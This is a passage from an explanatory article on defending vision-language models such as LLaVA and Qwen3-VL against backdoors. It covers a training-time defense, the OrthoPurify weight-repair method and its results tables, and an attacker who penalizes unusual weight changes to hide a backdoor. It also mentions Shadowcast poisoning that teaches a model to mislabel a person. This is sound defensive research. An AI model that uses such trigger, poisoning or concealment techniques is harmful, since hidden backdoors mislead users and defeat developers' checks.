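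Fang and colleagues tested the method on OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2 with six kinds of trigger and 5% of the data poisoned. They counted the attack as successful if the caption contained the word "banana". On OpenFlamingo, the success rate for COCO photographs fell from 97–99% to between 27% and 59%, depending on the trigger. The caption score (CIDEr) of a model without a backdoor fell from 98.9 to 89.4.

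A plain patch still worked 48.7% of the time, so an attacker who can try two or three pictures would probably succeed. The feature term seems to contribute more than the cross-view term, which Fang and colleagues call the core of the defense. Adding the feature term alone reduced the patch's success rate from 98.1% to 65.6%. Adding the cross-view term then reduced it to 53.7%, and the entropy term brought it to 48.7%. The order in which they added the terms could have affected these differences.

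The method needs no trusted clean data and doesn't slow the finished model. However, it roughly doubles the computation for training, and it can't help someone who has downloaded a model that already has a backdoor.

### Removing suspicious directions from the weights

For a model that is already tuned, the obvious repair is to tune it again on clean data. This had mixed results against ImgTrojan, and it is also unreliable against backdoors with an image trigger. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* tested it on six attacks and proposed a more precise method, OrthoPurify. The method looks for the part of the weight change that clean tuning would not have produced:

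1. Subtract the original weights from the tuned ones to get the weight change, $\Delta W$.
2. Tune a fresh copy of the original model on 64 trusted examples for eight steps, and compute its weight change too.
3. Find the ten input directions to which each weight change responds most strongly.
4. Match the two sets of directions as closely as possible, and flag those in the suspect model that are still more than 50 degrees from their match.
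5. Remove the flagged directions from the weight change.

If the columns of $D$ are the flagged directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the repaired weights are

$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{tuned}}-\Delta W\,DD^\top.$$

For an input $h$, the repaired layer therefore computes

$$W_{\text{repaired}}\,h=W_{\text{original}}\,h+\Delta W\,(h-DD^\top h).$$

The term $DD^\top h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along the flagged directions. The layer processes that part as it did before tuning and keeps its tuned behavior for the rest of $h$.

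The method works because the backdoor affects only a small part of the weight change. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the researchers compared the five strongest directions of each backdoored model with those of a cleanly tuned one. Most differed by less than 30 degrees, but for every attack, one direction differed by more than 70 degrees. A control experiment suggests that the choice of directions matters, not just their number. Removing the three flagged directions stopped a patch backdoor completely, while removing three random ones left it with an average success rate of 70.7%.

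The next table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO captions. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean data and then tunes the rest. The times are for the patch attack on one GPU, except for the two older methods, which used two.

| Repair | Clean examples | Patch | Blend | TrojVLM | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 97.9% | 100.0% | – |
| More clean tuning | 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 25 minutes |
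| Fine-pruning | 1,000 | 0.6% | 86.9% | 3.7% | 29 minutes |
| OrthoPurify | 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46 seconds |

OrthoPurify cut the attack success rate to 0% for all six attacks on both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, in captioning and in question answering. Each test used 512 images, so the true success rates are probably below about 0.6%. Clean tuning removed some backdoors from Qwen3-VL but sometimes ruined the model. In one case, it cut a blended trigger's success rate to 0.2%, but the question-answering score fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

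Most of the attacks trained only the connector, but the method also worked on two attacks that tuned all of LLaVA. It was slightly less effective against BadVision, which hides the backdoor in the vision encoder: the attack's success rate fell from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with 2.7% in a clean model. PurMM and CleanSight, two defenses that process each query as it arrives, also stopped the plain patch, but TrojVLM still succeeded 50.0% of the time against PurMM and 11.7% against CleanSight.

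The repair usually left ordinary performance intact, with some exceptions. LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4 after the repair removed one backdoor, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's caption score fell from 62.6 to 55.0 after it removed another.

An attacker who controls training can try to hide the backdoor by penalizing weight changes that clean tuning would not make. With a weak penalty, the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time before the repair and never afterwards. A slightly stronger penalty left the backdoor hardly working even before the repair. But for this test, the researchers lowered the angle for flagging a direction from 50 to 20 degrees. They recommend using the lowest angle that doesn't harm ordinary performance, which a developer would have to find by trying several.

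OrthoPurify needs the model's weights from before the suspect tuning. A developer who did the tuning has them, and so does anyone who downloads a tuned version of a known public model. The method is less useful when the backdoor was already present in the oldest available version. It also treats anything the model wouldn't learn from the 64 clean examples as suspicious, so it might remove a legitimate skill they don't cover along with the backdoor.

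All six attacks in the main tests use an image trigger and make the model produce one fixed sentence. Shadowcast does neither. Learning to call Trump "Biden" may change the weights much as learning any other name does, in which case no direction would stand out. For that kind of poison, the simplest repair may be to tune the model on correctly captioned photographs of the original concept. Such tuning probably helped neutralize Shadowcast in *BackdoorVLM*. The developer would first have to find out which concept the attacker chose.
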